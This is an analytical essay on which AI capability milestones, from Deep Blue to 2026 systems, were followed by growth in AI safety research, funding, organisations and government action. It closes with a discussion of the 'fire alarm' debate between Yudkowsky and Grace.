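# Why some AI breakthroughs set off growth in AI safety work and others did not

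## The question, the milestones and the five candidate factors

AI safety work is research, policy work and organising that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to and including people losing control of the systems they build. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the worry back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. This remained speculation for decades. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

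In 2014 those two institutes still did almost all AI safety work. FHI worked mostly on long-run strategy, and MIRI pursued a technical agenda that had little to do with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, which is behind most recent progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their joint spending that year at $1.75 million. The figure covers only organisations that explicitly set out to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It omits computer scientists who verify or audit software for other reasons, because their relevance and budgets are much harder to assess, and it also omits near-term AI policy. The count is narrow, but other observers had the same impression. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by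 the funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, puts the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each and describes limited interest among mainstream computer scientists before an open letter on AI that year. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, the blogger Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky complaining in mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI, which was unfair to FHI but otherwise close to accurate.

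The field has grown many times over since then, and people often explain its growth as a response to shocks. In this account, people began to take advanced AI seriously after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and governments began to do so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Yet other advances of similar technical merit had little visible effect on safety work. If the difference is real, something other than technical merit must explain it.

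### What counts as a response

A capability milestone is a public demonstration that an AI system can do something no earlier system could. It is a *triggering* milestone if some measure of safety work grows faster than its earlier trend within about two years, and documents or testimony connect that growth to the milestone. It is an *ignored* milestone if no such growth follows in the measure under discussion.

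Both conditions matter because the field started so small. Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed the money on to researchers, was more than five times what the whole field had spent in 2014. One donor's decision can therefore change the field's growth, and whichever milestone happened around the same time will look like the cause. Testimony helps separate cause from coincidence, though people don't always describe their own motives accurately.

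The two-year limit is a judgement call. It would count a milestone as ignored if it worked slowly, by changing what researchers thought possible over five or six years. Windows also overlap, as they do for two of the milestones below, which fell within six months of each other in 2020. The window is still open for any milestone from 2026, so it would be premature to call one "ignored".

"Ignored" also needs an answer to "by whom?". Four audiences can respond to a milestone, and each leaves its own kind of trace:

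- The public responds in opinion polls, internet searches and demand for news about AI risk.
- Governments respond with hearings, laws, summits and new agencies. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records a cluster of these in 2023, among them the first international AI Safety Summit and the institutes that Britain and the United States set up.
- Funders respond with grants.
- Researchers respond by changing what they work on. The usual measure is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work.

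A milestone can prompt a response from one of these audiences and not another. Millions of Americans watched an IBM computer win a television quiz show in 2011, but three years later almost all the money for AI safety still went to two institutes. Much of the disagreement over which breakthroughs "mattered" comes from people looking at different evidence of their effects.

### The milestones

The cases are thirteen milestones from 1997 to 2026. Several of the later ones involve large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code.

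| Milestone | What the system did | Who could watch it or use it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (IBM, May 1997) | Beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games | A worldwide audience could watch; the public could not play it |
| Watson (IBM, February 2011) | Beat the two best-known champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Television viewers; no public access |
| AlexNet (University of Toronto, autumn 2012) | Identified the contents of photographs far more accurately than rival programs | Mainly computer vision researchers |
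| DQN, the Atari player (DeepMind, December 2013 and February 2015) | Learned to play many video games from the screen image and the score | Mainly readers of research papers |
| AlphaGo (DeepMind, March 2016) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players | A mass live audience; no public access |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, mid-2020) | Carried out many different writing and reasoning tasks on written instructions | Developers whom OpenAI approved; others saw samples |
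| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, November 2020) | Predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory work | Participants in a scientific contest; biologists more widely from 2021 |
| Minerva (Google, June 2022) | Solved about half of a standard set of competition mathematics problems | Readers of the paper and of sample answers |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 (OpenAI, November 2022 and March 2023) | Conversed, wrote and coded on request; GPT-4 did so markedly better | Almost anyone with an internet connection, ChatGPT for free |
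| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | Reasoned through mathematics and coding problems at close to the level of the best American models | Anyone, through a free app or by downloading the model |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold (OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025) | Reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the leading school mathematics contest | The public could read the answers; the models were experimental |
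| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Exploited software flaws far better than earlier models | Selected organisations, to secure their own software |
| Proofs of famous problems (several developers, 2026) | Settled well-known questions in mathematics that had long been open | Anyone could read the proofs; some of the models were not public |

The systems in the older rows worked in very different ways. Deep Blue relied on brute force, examining 200 million chess positions a second on its way to a 3.5–2.5 win, according to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*. The live broadcast on IBM's website set a world record for an internet event, according to History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue*. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match, says more than 300 members of the press were accredited for a room that held 90. Watson ran hundreds of algorithms on each question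 and pressed the buzzer only when enough of them agreed, as IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* explains. Its three evenings on air lifted *Jeopardy!*'s ratings 30% above the previous February's average, according to Next TV's *IBM's Watson*.

AlexNet had no such stage. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, trained it on two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. When he presented it at a conference in Florence in October 2012, veteran vision researchers were not convinced. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. This was a response in AI research, not in AI safety, though the two are easy to confuse.

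Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network received only the screen pixels, the score and the list of possible moves, and its design and settings stayed the same across seven Atari games. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that across 49 games, DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 and reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's level on more than half. A year later, DeepMind, the company behind DQN, drew a much larger audience with AlphaGo. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched live as AlphaGo won four games out of five.

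GPT-3 could attempt a wider range of tasks than any of these systems. Burden et al. list sums, summaries, essays, poems and conversation, with only the written instruction changing between tasks. AlphaFold 2 tackled one important problem, predicting protein shapes, which Turner describes in *10 AI milestones of the last 10 years* as a holy grail of biology for fifty years. ChatGPT then made a language model available to the public, and Turner reports that more than a million people had used it within a week.

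### Five candidate factors

Five features of a milestone, or of the world at the time, could be why safety work grows after it. Each has a simple causal explanation.

- **Public attention:** when the public, the press and politicians notice a milestone, worry about AI becomes a respectable topic, and those who want to act on it meet less resistance.
- **Direct use:** people who try a system themselves form their own view of what it can do, and a first-hand impression persuades them more than a report.
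- **Apparent generality:** a system that seems able to do many things looks like a step towards AI that could do anything, whereas a chess machine looks like a chess machine.
- **Forecast surprise:** a milestone that arrives years before experts expected it tells them that their other forecasts may also be too slow, so preparation becomes urgent.
- **Readiness:** a milestone produces new safety work only where funders, organisations and trained people who already care about the problem can turn alarm into grants and jobs.

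Readiness differs from the other four factors because it describes the world rather than the AI system. It could also work in combination with them. In 1997, for example, there were hardly any AI safety organisations to benefit from an astonishing demonstration.

The case of ChatGPT alone is not enough to separate these explanations, because it fits all of them. ChatGPT was famous, free to use and visibly general, and it arrived when the field already had money and staff. Systems with only some of these advantages are more useful for comparison. Deep Blue and Watson got attention, but the public did not use them. DQN demonstrated learning across tasks, but few people outside the research world saw it. GPT-3 showed still greater range, though most people had no access to it. DeepSeek R1 is close to a reverse check, since it was free and famous but arrived after the public already knew ChatGPT.

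### Choosing the cases

Studying triggers by asking people which breakthroughs changed their minds, then looking for what those breakthroughs have in common, would make fame look important even if it weren't. Nearly all the milestones people remember will be famous, because fame is part of why people remember them, and the sample would leave out the famous milestones that changed nothing.

Turner's list shows how hindsight affects which advances get selected. Turner wrote it for the Royal Institution after ChatGPT's release, to explain how the technology had got that far. The ten entries include deepfake videos, a humanoid robot called Sophia, and GPT-1, a 2018 language model that matters mainly because of the models that descended from it. The list omits DQN and GPT-3. It works well enough as an introduction for general readers, but it is not evidence of which advances looked important when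 they happened.

A better sample comes from a list that somebody made before the outcome was known. There is a good one from May 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the progress that Open Philanthropy found most telling, in an overview that his colleague Daniel Dewey had compiled. It has four entries:

- Computer vision, where the best programs' error rate on a standard test fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, against 5.1% for a trained person.
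- Speech recognition, where the error rate on a standard set of recordings fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015.
- AlphaGo's victories.
- The spread of deep learning to new tasks, with the Atari player as one example.

The milestones are results that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers judged to have been impressive, significant or surprising to academic AI researchers. Karnofsky says the list omits Watson and self-driving cars, which might seem significant to outsiders but did not meet that standard.

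This is useful because it holds technical importance roughly constant while public fame varies widely. Speech recognition, for example, appeared with Go on a 2016 list of the most impressive advances in AI, but hardly anyone now names it among the events that made people worry. Watson is a useful contrast because the public noticed it but specialists discounted it.

The list has its own weaknesses. The advisers Karnofsky consulted most were three fairly junior researchers whom he described as close friends. Surprise was one criterion for inclusion, so the list cannot cleanly test whether surprise matters. The list was also part of a post explaining a funder's plan to make AI risk a major priority, so one important response was already under way when Dewey drew it up. Because the list stops in 2016, the later milestones in the table lack its protection against hindsight, and conclusions that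 rest on them alone deserve less confidence.

Though common, the claim that AlphaGo triggered growth in AI safety work is not established. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and AI Impacts estimates that the field's spending had roughly doubled before the match. Writing in December 2016, Peter gave a large share of the credit for the changes since 2014 to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Burden et al. credit the same book and the deep learning revolution as a whole, which includes AlphaGo's win among other feats. Timelines Wiki's summary of the highlights of 2016 lists a new research centre, a landmark paper and Open Philanthropy's growing commitment, but not AlphaGo.

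The match may still have mattered. Histories of this kind focus on organisations and grants, mostly American and British, and could easily miss a student in Seoul or Beijing who changed plans after watching it. Spending in 2015 also cannot show what would have happened in 2017 without AlphaGo.

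## What grew after each milestone

### Headcount

McAleese produced the two most detailed counts of people working on AI safety. Both separate technical research, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or finding out what goes on inside them, from non-technical work, which is policy, governance and advocacy. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), published two months before ChatGPT came out, put the field at about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put it at about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work.

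That is compound growth of about 26% a year over three years on the technical side and 71% on the non-technical side. Both rates are too high, especially the second, because McAleese drew up a different list of organisations each time. Ten bodies that already existed by the end of 2021, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, account for 107 of the non-technical FTEs in 2025 but are not on the 2022 list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence went from 4 FTEs to 25, and a researcher who works there told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned risks from advanced AI. McAleese's 2022 estimate of non-technical staff was also imprecise, with a range of 41 to 203.

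One remedy is to use the 2025 list for both years. Organisations on it that were open in 2022 add up to 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, which cuts the growth rates to about 16% and 19%. These rates are probably too low, because McAleese's method counts every organisation at its present size in every year since it started. Apart Research, for example, counts as 30 people throughout, although the 2022 count listed only 4. The real rates probably lie between these and the earlier pair, which leaves a very wide range for non-technical work.

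The same shortcut makes the year-by-year series unreliable. It lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards, though AI Impacts found only three or four there at the end of 2016. The series rises only when a new organisation is founded, and it rises by that organisation's size in 2025, so it never shows hiring at existing labs.

Uncertain starting dates matter for AlphaGo because the estimated number of technical AI safety staff nearly doubles in 2016, from 56 full-time equivalents (FTEs) to 108. Of the 52 additional FTEs, 15 belong to OpenAI, which Timelines Wiki dates to 2015. Another 24 belong to two university groups whose starting years McAleese described in 2022 as rough guesses. Without these three groups, the increase is 13 FTEs.

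Headcounts made at the time avoid the problem. McAleese collected several: about 30 technical researchers in 2017, about 50 in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 300 in 2022, depending on the estimate. The counts did not share a definition, so the changes between them are rough. Still, like the later series, they show technical growth speeding up around 2020, well before ChatGPT. The non-technical series speeds up around 2023, though McAleese found that a straight line fits it well from 2010 onward.

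McAleese also projected the trend in the 2022 count forward, which allows a direct check on ChatGPT's effect. The projection was 484 technical FTEs in 2025, and the new count found 604. But 48 of the 120 extra FTEs come from three organisations that started before 2022 and were missing from the first list: the Stanford Center for AI Safety, the research centre Constellation and Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin. Technical headcount in 2025 was therefore not far above the pre-ChatGPT trend.

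Neither count covers everyone. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that the centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The researcher also pointed out that many academics do safety research without belonging to a self-described AI safety organisation. If computer science departments took up safety research after ChatGPT, these counts would mostly leave it out.

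### New organisations

Only the founding dates in the 2025 list give real information about individual years. The entries, sorted by founding date, are as follows.

| Year | New technical organisations | New non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 3 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
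| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

The counts in the early rows are too low because a list compiled in 2025 favours organisations that survived until then. This one includes only three that closed. Timelines Wiki records launches missing from the list, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017, Ought and the Median Group in 2018, and AI Safety Support in 2020. But adding a few names to the years before 2021 would not hide the change in the technical column.

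That change came before ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of that year's new organisations were already running. The number of new technical organisations on the list barely changed, from 23 in 2021 and 2022 to 25 in 2023 and 2024, while the number of new non-technical organisations rose from 6 to 18.

Governments account for a good part of this growth. In McAleese's list, non-technical organizations that opened in 2023 or later have 195 FTEs, 85 of them at the European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The British institute, which began as the AI Safety Institute, is also the largest entry on the technical list, with 50 FTEs, more than the number of safety researchers McAleese credits to either Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The clearest gain in technical research after ChatGPT therefore came from a government hiring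 researchers.

### Papers and trainees

New forum posts and preprints on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Posts grew much faster than preprints. Part of the increase reflects a new place to publish, since the Alignment Forum, the main site for such posts, only opened in 2018. The available count ends just as ChatGPT arrived.

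A cruder indicator for policy research is the number of people who label their profiles "AI governance" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. McAleese counted 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This increase fits the rise in policy organisations after ChatGPT, but it probably overstates the field's growth, because labels are easy to add and scholars who already worked on technology policy could adopt this one once the subject became fashionable.

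Training programmes expanded over the same years. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022, according to a reader who replied to McAleese. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported that it was training more than 100 people a year by early 2025. These figures count places, which depend on a programme's funding and number of mentors. Application numbers would be better evidence of how many people a milestone had moved to change careers.

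Manifund's running digest, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), reports that a new grant scheme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for a round that closed in July 2026 and funded 33 of them. This was the scheme's first round, so the figures do not show whether demand for grants had risen. The digest also covers BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a training organisation and had made 1,276 grants to people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity by November 2026. It made all but 27 of them after deciding that year to give grants on a large scale, so the increase reflects a change in BlueDot's policy as much as a change in the number of applicants.

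### Money

The best record for the years around AlphaGo is AI Impacts' tally of spending across the whole AI safety field. Spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of about $9 million for 2017. A second version of the forecast is $10.5 million, partly because it allows for spending on rationality training. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, an undated notice from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, also puts the total well under $10 million a year.

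On these figures, spending grew at a similar pace in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and in 2016, by 87% and 100% respectively. Some of the 2016 growth came from decisions that predate AlphaGo. The Future of Life Institute had chosen its grantees in 2015, and the money took months to pass through university offices before anyone could spend it.

AI Impacts made its forecast for 2017 in February of that year, and larger sums followed. Timelines Wiki records 2017 grants from Open Philanthropy of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The OpenAI grant alone is more than three times what AI Impacts expected the entire field to spend, although a grant may cover several years and AI Impacts counted money only when it paid for work. Funding commitments therefore jumped within two years of AlphaGo. The match may have strengthened Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk but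 did not create it, since Berger notes that the funder had supported such work since 2015. Timelines Wiki dates its decision to make AI safety a focus area to 2016.

Funding kept growing afterwards, in large, irregular steps. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur who had supported the field since its early days, increased his giving to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. Timelines Wiki attributes most of that increase to a rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

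After 2022, the funding figures come mostly from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The AI safety grants in its public database add up to about $46 million for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives much higher totals: $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The two sets of totals are not comparable, and most of the apparent rise from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 comes from switching sources.

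Several things separate $63.6 million from $168 million for the same funder in the same year:

- The larger figure covers technical safety, security and field-building. Open Philanthropy ran much of its field-building, such as training and career grants, as a separate programme from its AI grants, so a count of grants with an AI safety label could easily miss it.
- The database generally leaves out money that other donors gave on Open Philanthropy's advice. Berger, its chief executive, put other donors' share at about 15% of all the funds it raised or directed in 2024. That covers every cause, and much of it went to a fund against lead poisoning, so it probably closes only a small part of the gap.
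- Grants can enter the database late or not at all. The $63.6 million total dates from January 2025, when some of the previous year's grants may not have appeared yet. Manifund noticed in November 2026 that a $160 million grant from that July, the funder's largest ever for AI safety, was still missing.

How much each of these contributes is unclear, so it is safer to compare years only within one source. The database total grew by 38% from 2023 to 2024. Coefficient Giving's own total doubled from 2024 to 2025 and is on course to nearly triple in 2026.

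The first full year after ChatGPT, 2023, matters most here. Coefficient Giving's own series begins a year too late to cover it, but there is good testimony. Open Philanthropy said that in 2022 it "significantly expanded" its longtermist grantmaking (grants meant to protect the long-run future, mainly from AI and pandemics). Berger (2024) then wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that its grantmaking against catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet". In 2023 the organisation instead hired many staff so that it could give more later. Another large source of money had been lost when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

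Broader funding data weakly support the same conclusion. *Historical EA funding data (2025)* combines the grant databases of several funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. A reader used it to calculate that longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, but the databases lacked many unpublished grants. A separate comparison that included more donors found that effective altruist funding as a whole grew from 2023 to 2024. Philanthropy for AI safety may have been flat or fallen slightly in 2023, and nothing suggests that it surged.

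Donors eventually responded to ChatGPT. In 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), citing the "onslaught" of new AI models. Berger reports that the technical team spent roughly $25 million on such tests in 2024. The big AI companies were no quicker to respond. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in October 2023, and Manifund says the fund gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025.

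The largest rise came much later. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in the whole of 2025. It attributed the increase to general progress in AI and an expected wave of new donors, not to any single milestone. Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. The 2026 total also includes a good deal of hoped-for spending, such as $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

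Some of the growth outside Coefficient Giving also came from its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, recommended $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Tallinn's share of the 2026 main round was $34.1 million, roughly the fund's total for the year before, and nearly all of the rest came from Moskovitz.

### What governments did in 2023

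Governments acted within months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, while philanthropy did not grow. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) reports that hundreds of figures from industry, policy and universities signed it, asking for an immediate halt to the development of any system "more powerful than GPT-4". The letter is direct evidence of a link to GPT-4, because the signatories used that model as the threshold for what they wanted to stop.

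In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. That was more than double the AI safety funding listed in Open Philanthropy's database for the whole year, though the government did not have to spend it in one year. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and many leading AI researchers signed it.

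The government response peaked in the autumn. At the end of October, the United States issued an executive order on AI. Days later, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a joint declaration. The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States created its own institute. Berger also lists one in Japan.

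No earlier milestone had an effect like this. The nearest parallel is from 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, when the Obama administration tried to understand AI safety, according to Timelines Wiki. Those efforts did not produce a new safety agency, and the wiki does not connect them to the match.

Berger found less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, citing a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to carry out risk assessments before releasing a model. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The new offices kept hiring anyway. The European AI Office opened in 2024, and a year later it had about 50 full-time equivalent staff by McAleese's count, more than any other organization on the non-technical list.

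### Before and after AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Three of the milestones are recent enough to have usable data, and the two calendar years after each have ended. Each can be tested the same way, by comparing the number of new organisations in the two calendar years before and after it, checking whether funding or government activity changed pace, and looking for a document or witness that connects any change to the milestone.

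The test must allow for how long different responses take. A funder can act in weeks. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved one grant twelve days after first speaking with the applicant. A founder can start an organisation within a year. A student who decides to become a safety researcher may first need a doctorate, which commonly takes four to six years, although short programmes like MATS offer a quicker route. Two years is long enough to judge a milestone's effect on funding, new organisations and governments, but too short to judge its effect on headcount.

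**AlphaGo.** The list has one new technical organisation for 2014 and 2015 and six for 2016 and 2017. It counts OpenAI in the later period, but OpenAI belongs in 2015, so the corrected counts are two before and five after, and two of those five have guessed dates. New non-technical organisations rose from three to four, but the four include OpenAI again and the Leverhulme Centre, which Timelines Wiki dates to 2015. Moving both to 2015 makes the counts five before and two after. Spending kept roughly its earlier pace in 2016, and the big grants of 2017 came from a funder that had supported such work since before the match. On this evidence, AlphaGo does not qualify as a triggering milestone.

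A slower effect is harder to rule out. An undergraduate who watched the AlphaGo match in 2016 and went on to a doctorate would have been ready for a research job around 2021 or 2022, when technical safety work was expanding fastest. Distinguishing a delayed response to AlphaGo from a quick response to GPT-3 would require testimony from the people who joined, because the dates are consistent with both.

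**GPT-3** came out in mid-2020, so this comparison leaves out that year. The list has two new technical organisations for 2018 and 2019 (four if Ought and the Median Group are counted) and 23 for 2021 and 2022, which is the most lopsided comparison in the data. Headcounts made at the time also at least doubled between 2020 and 2022. The number of new non-technical organisations barely changed, with seven before and six after.

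GPT-3 is the best candidate for what set off the growth in technical research, but the raw numbers make the case look stronger than it is. Two of the most prominent new organisations were started by people who left OpenAI, the company that built GPT-3. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. They knew the technology first-hand, but people leave companies for many reasons, and Timelines Wiki says only that GPT-3 led to more discussion of safety. It also notes that Redwood Research, another of the new groups, seems to have started in 2019 and scaled up in 2021. More money was available in these years too, some of it from cryptocurrency gains. The period after AlphaFold 2 overlaps almost entirely with the period after GPT-3, although none of this evidence connects AlphaFold 2 to the new groups.

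**ChatGPT and GPT-4.** The number of new non-technical organisations tripled, from 6 to 18. Governments created offices, spent money and signed a declaration, and the pause letter explicitly links the start of that sequence to GPT-4. The growth in non-technical and government work clearly passes both parts of the test. The number of new technical organisations rose only from 23 to 25, and philanthropy hardly changed in 2023, but both had already grown to high levels by the time ChatGPT appeared. It is too early to judge the effect on technical headcount, because most students whom ChatGPT drew towards the field will finish their doctorates in 2027 or later.

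The other milestones came too early or too recently for this comparison. MIRI opened three years after Deep Blue, outside the window, and Timelines Wiki gives its original aim as building a friendly AI, with no mention of chess. The field was still tiny in 2014, three years after Watson and two after AlexNet. The milestones of 2025 and 2026 coincided with by far the largest increase in funding, but they came too close together to tell apart in yearly totals.

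In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant may be a response to that year's AI proofs. The timing fits, but the funder does not mention them as the reason.

The table below shows how governments, funders and researchers responded to each milestone. It omits public reaction, which opinion polls measure better than grants or new organisations do.

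| Milestone | Governments | Funders | Researchers and new organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | No clear response | No clear response | None within two years |
| Watson (2011) | No clear response | Field still tiny in 2014 | A few small centres, with no link to Watson |
| AlexNet (2012) | No clear response | Field still tiny in 2014 | A few new organisations by 2014, with no direct link |
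| DQN (2013–15) | No clear response | Spending nearly doubled in 2015, with other causes at work | Growth mostly at MIRI, which did little with deep learning |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Some official interest in 2016, with no link to the match | Earlier pace continued in 2016; large grants in 2017 from a funder active since 2015 | No clear rise within two years; a slow effect is possible |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No clear response | More money by 2021, partly from cryptocurrency | Sharp rise in technical organisations; link plausible |
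| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | No clear response | Same period as GPT-3 | Same rise as for GPT-3, with no link to AlphaFold |
| Minerva (2022) | Impossible to separate from ChatGPT | Impossible to separate from ChatGPT | Impossible to separate from ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2022–23) | Strong and well documented | Little change in 2023; moderate growth in 2024 | Policy organisations tripled; technical ones held steady |
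| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Window still open | Very large rise in 2025–26, with no link to R1 | Window still open |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold (2025) | Window still open | Same rise, with no specific link | Window still open |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Window still open | Same rise, with no specific link | Window still open |
| Proofs of famous problems (2026) | Window still open | Same rise; one grant aimed at mathematicians | Window still open |

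## Public attention

Press coverage can put a risk on the political agenda. When a milestone makes the news, reporters ask ministers what they plan to do about it, and ministers who had no position on AI need one. Something like this happened in Britain at the end of May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction made headlines. The polling company YouGov (2023) quotes the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, assuring worried people that "the government is looking very carefully at this". The headlines did not start the policy, since Sunak's government had already announced its AI taskforce, but they got a head of government to discuss existential risk from AI as ordinary public business.

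Attention can also affect people who are already worried but keep quiet. A researcher may suspect that advanced AI will be dangerous but say nothing, for fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues who may be silent for the same reason. An event that everybody sees, and that everybody knows the others have seen, might let them all speak up at once. People in the field have long argued about whether any advance in AI could do this.

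### Could a milestone work like a fire alarm?

In 2017, a year after AlphaGo's match, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI breakthrough could serve as such an alarm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time.

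Yudkowsky thinks people in the smoky room try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so each mistakes the others' feigned calm for real calm. Visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, since many alarms are false. The alarm still gets people to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else hears it too, so nobody is embarrassed to go.

Yudkowsky thought AI progress would only ever give ambiguous signs that AGI was close. People misjudge how hard tasks are for machines, and the impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. A sceptic can therefore always reply that the task turned out to be easy. That reply was mostly right for Deep Blue, because people learned more from the match about chess than about progress towards AGI. AlphaGo worried Yudkowsky more, because its methods looked fairly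 general, but nobody could prove that it was a sign of AGI within ten years. Prominent researchers had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine struck them as intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would be met too late to help.

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agreed that shame about looking frightened makes people less cautious. But she doubted that they need one great event to overcome it, or that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and people surrounded by impassive actors still stayed in their seats. Grace suspects that when people do leave a building, they often leave because someone in authority tells them to, or because the alarm gives them a reason to cite other than their own fear. This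 kind of help comes in degrees, and GPT-3 provided some of it, since asking a colleague "have you seen GPT-3?" is easier than announcing that AI seems scary.

Grace's historical cases support the same conclusion. Bans on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had presumably been worried and investigating before that. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genetic material from different organisms, began with a handful of scientists and grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists opposed the concerned group until the end. Grace also noted that people build fire alarms rather than finding them in nature. A change in the social situation is therefore more likely than a technical feat to make a worry respectable. By that standard, she wrote, Stephen Hawking's public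 warning about AI was arguably more of an alarm than AlphaGo.

A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that this does not refute Yudkowsky, because if most risks never get an alarm, that could simply be bad news about most risks. The objection is fair, but the two essays still make different predictions. Yudkowsky expected people to stay uncertain and embarrassed until very near the end, while Grace expected concern to ratchet up as evidence and discussion accumulated.

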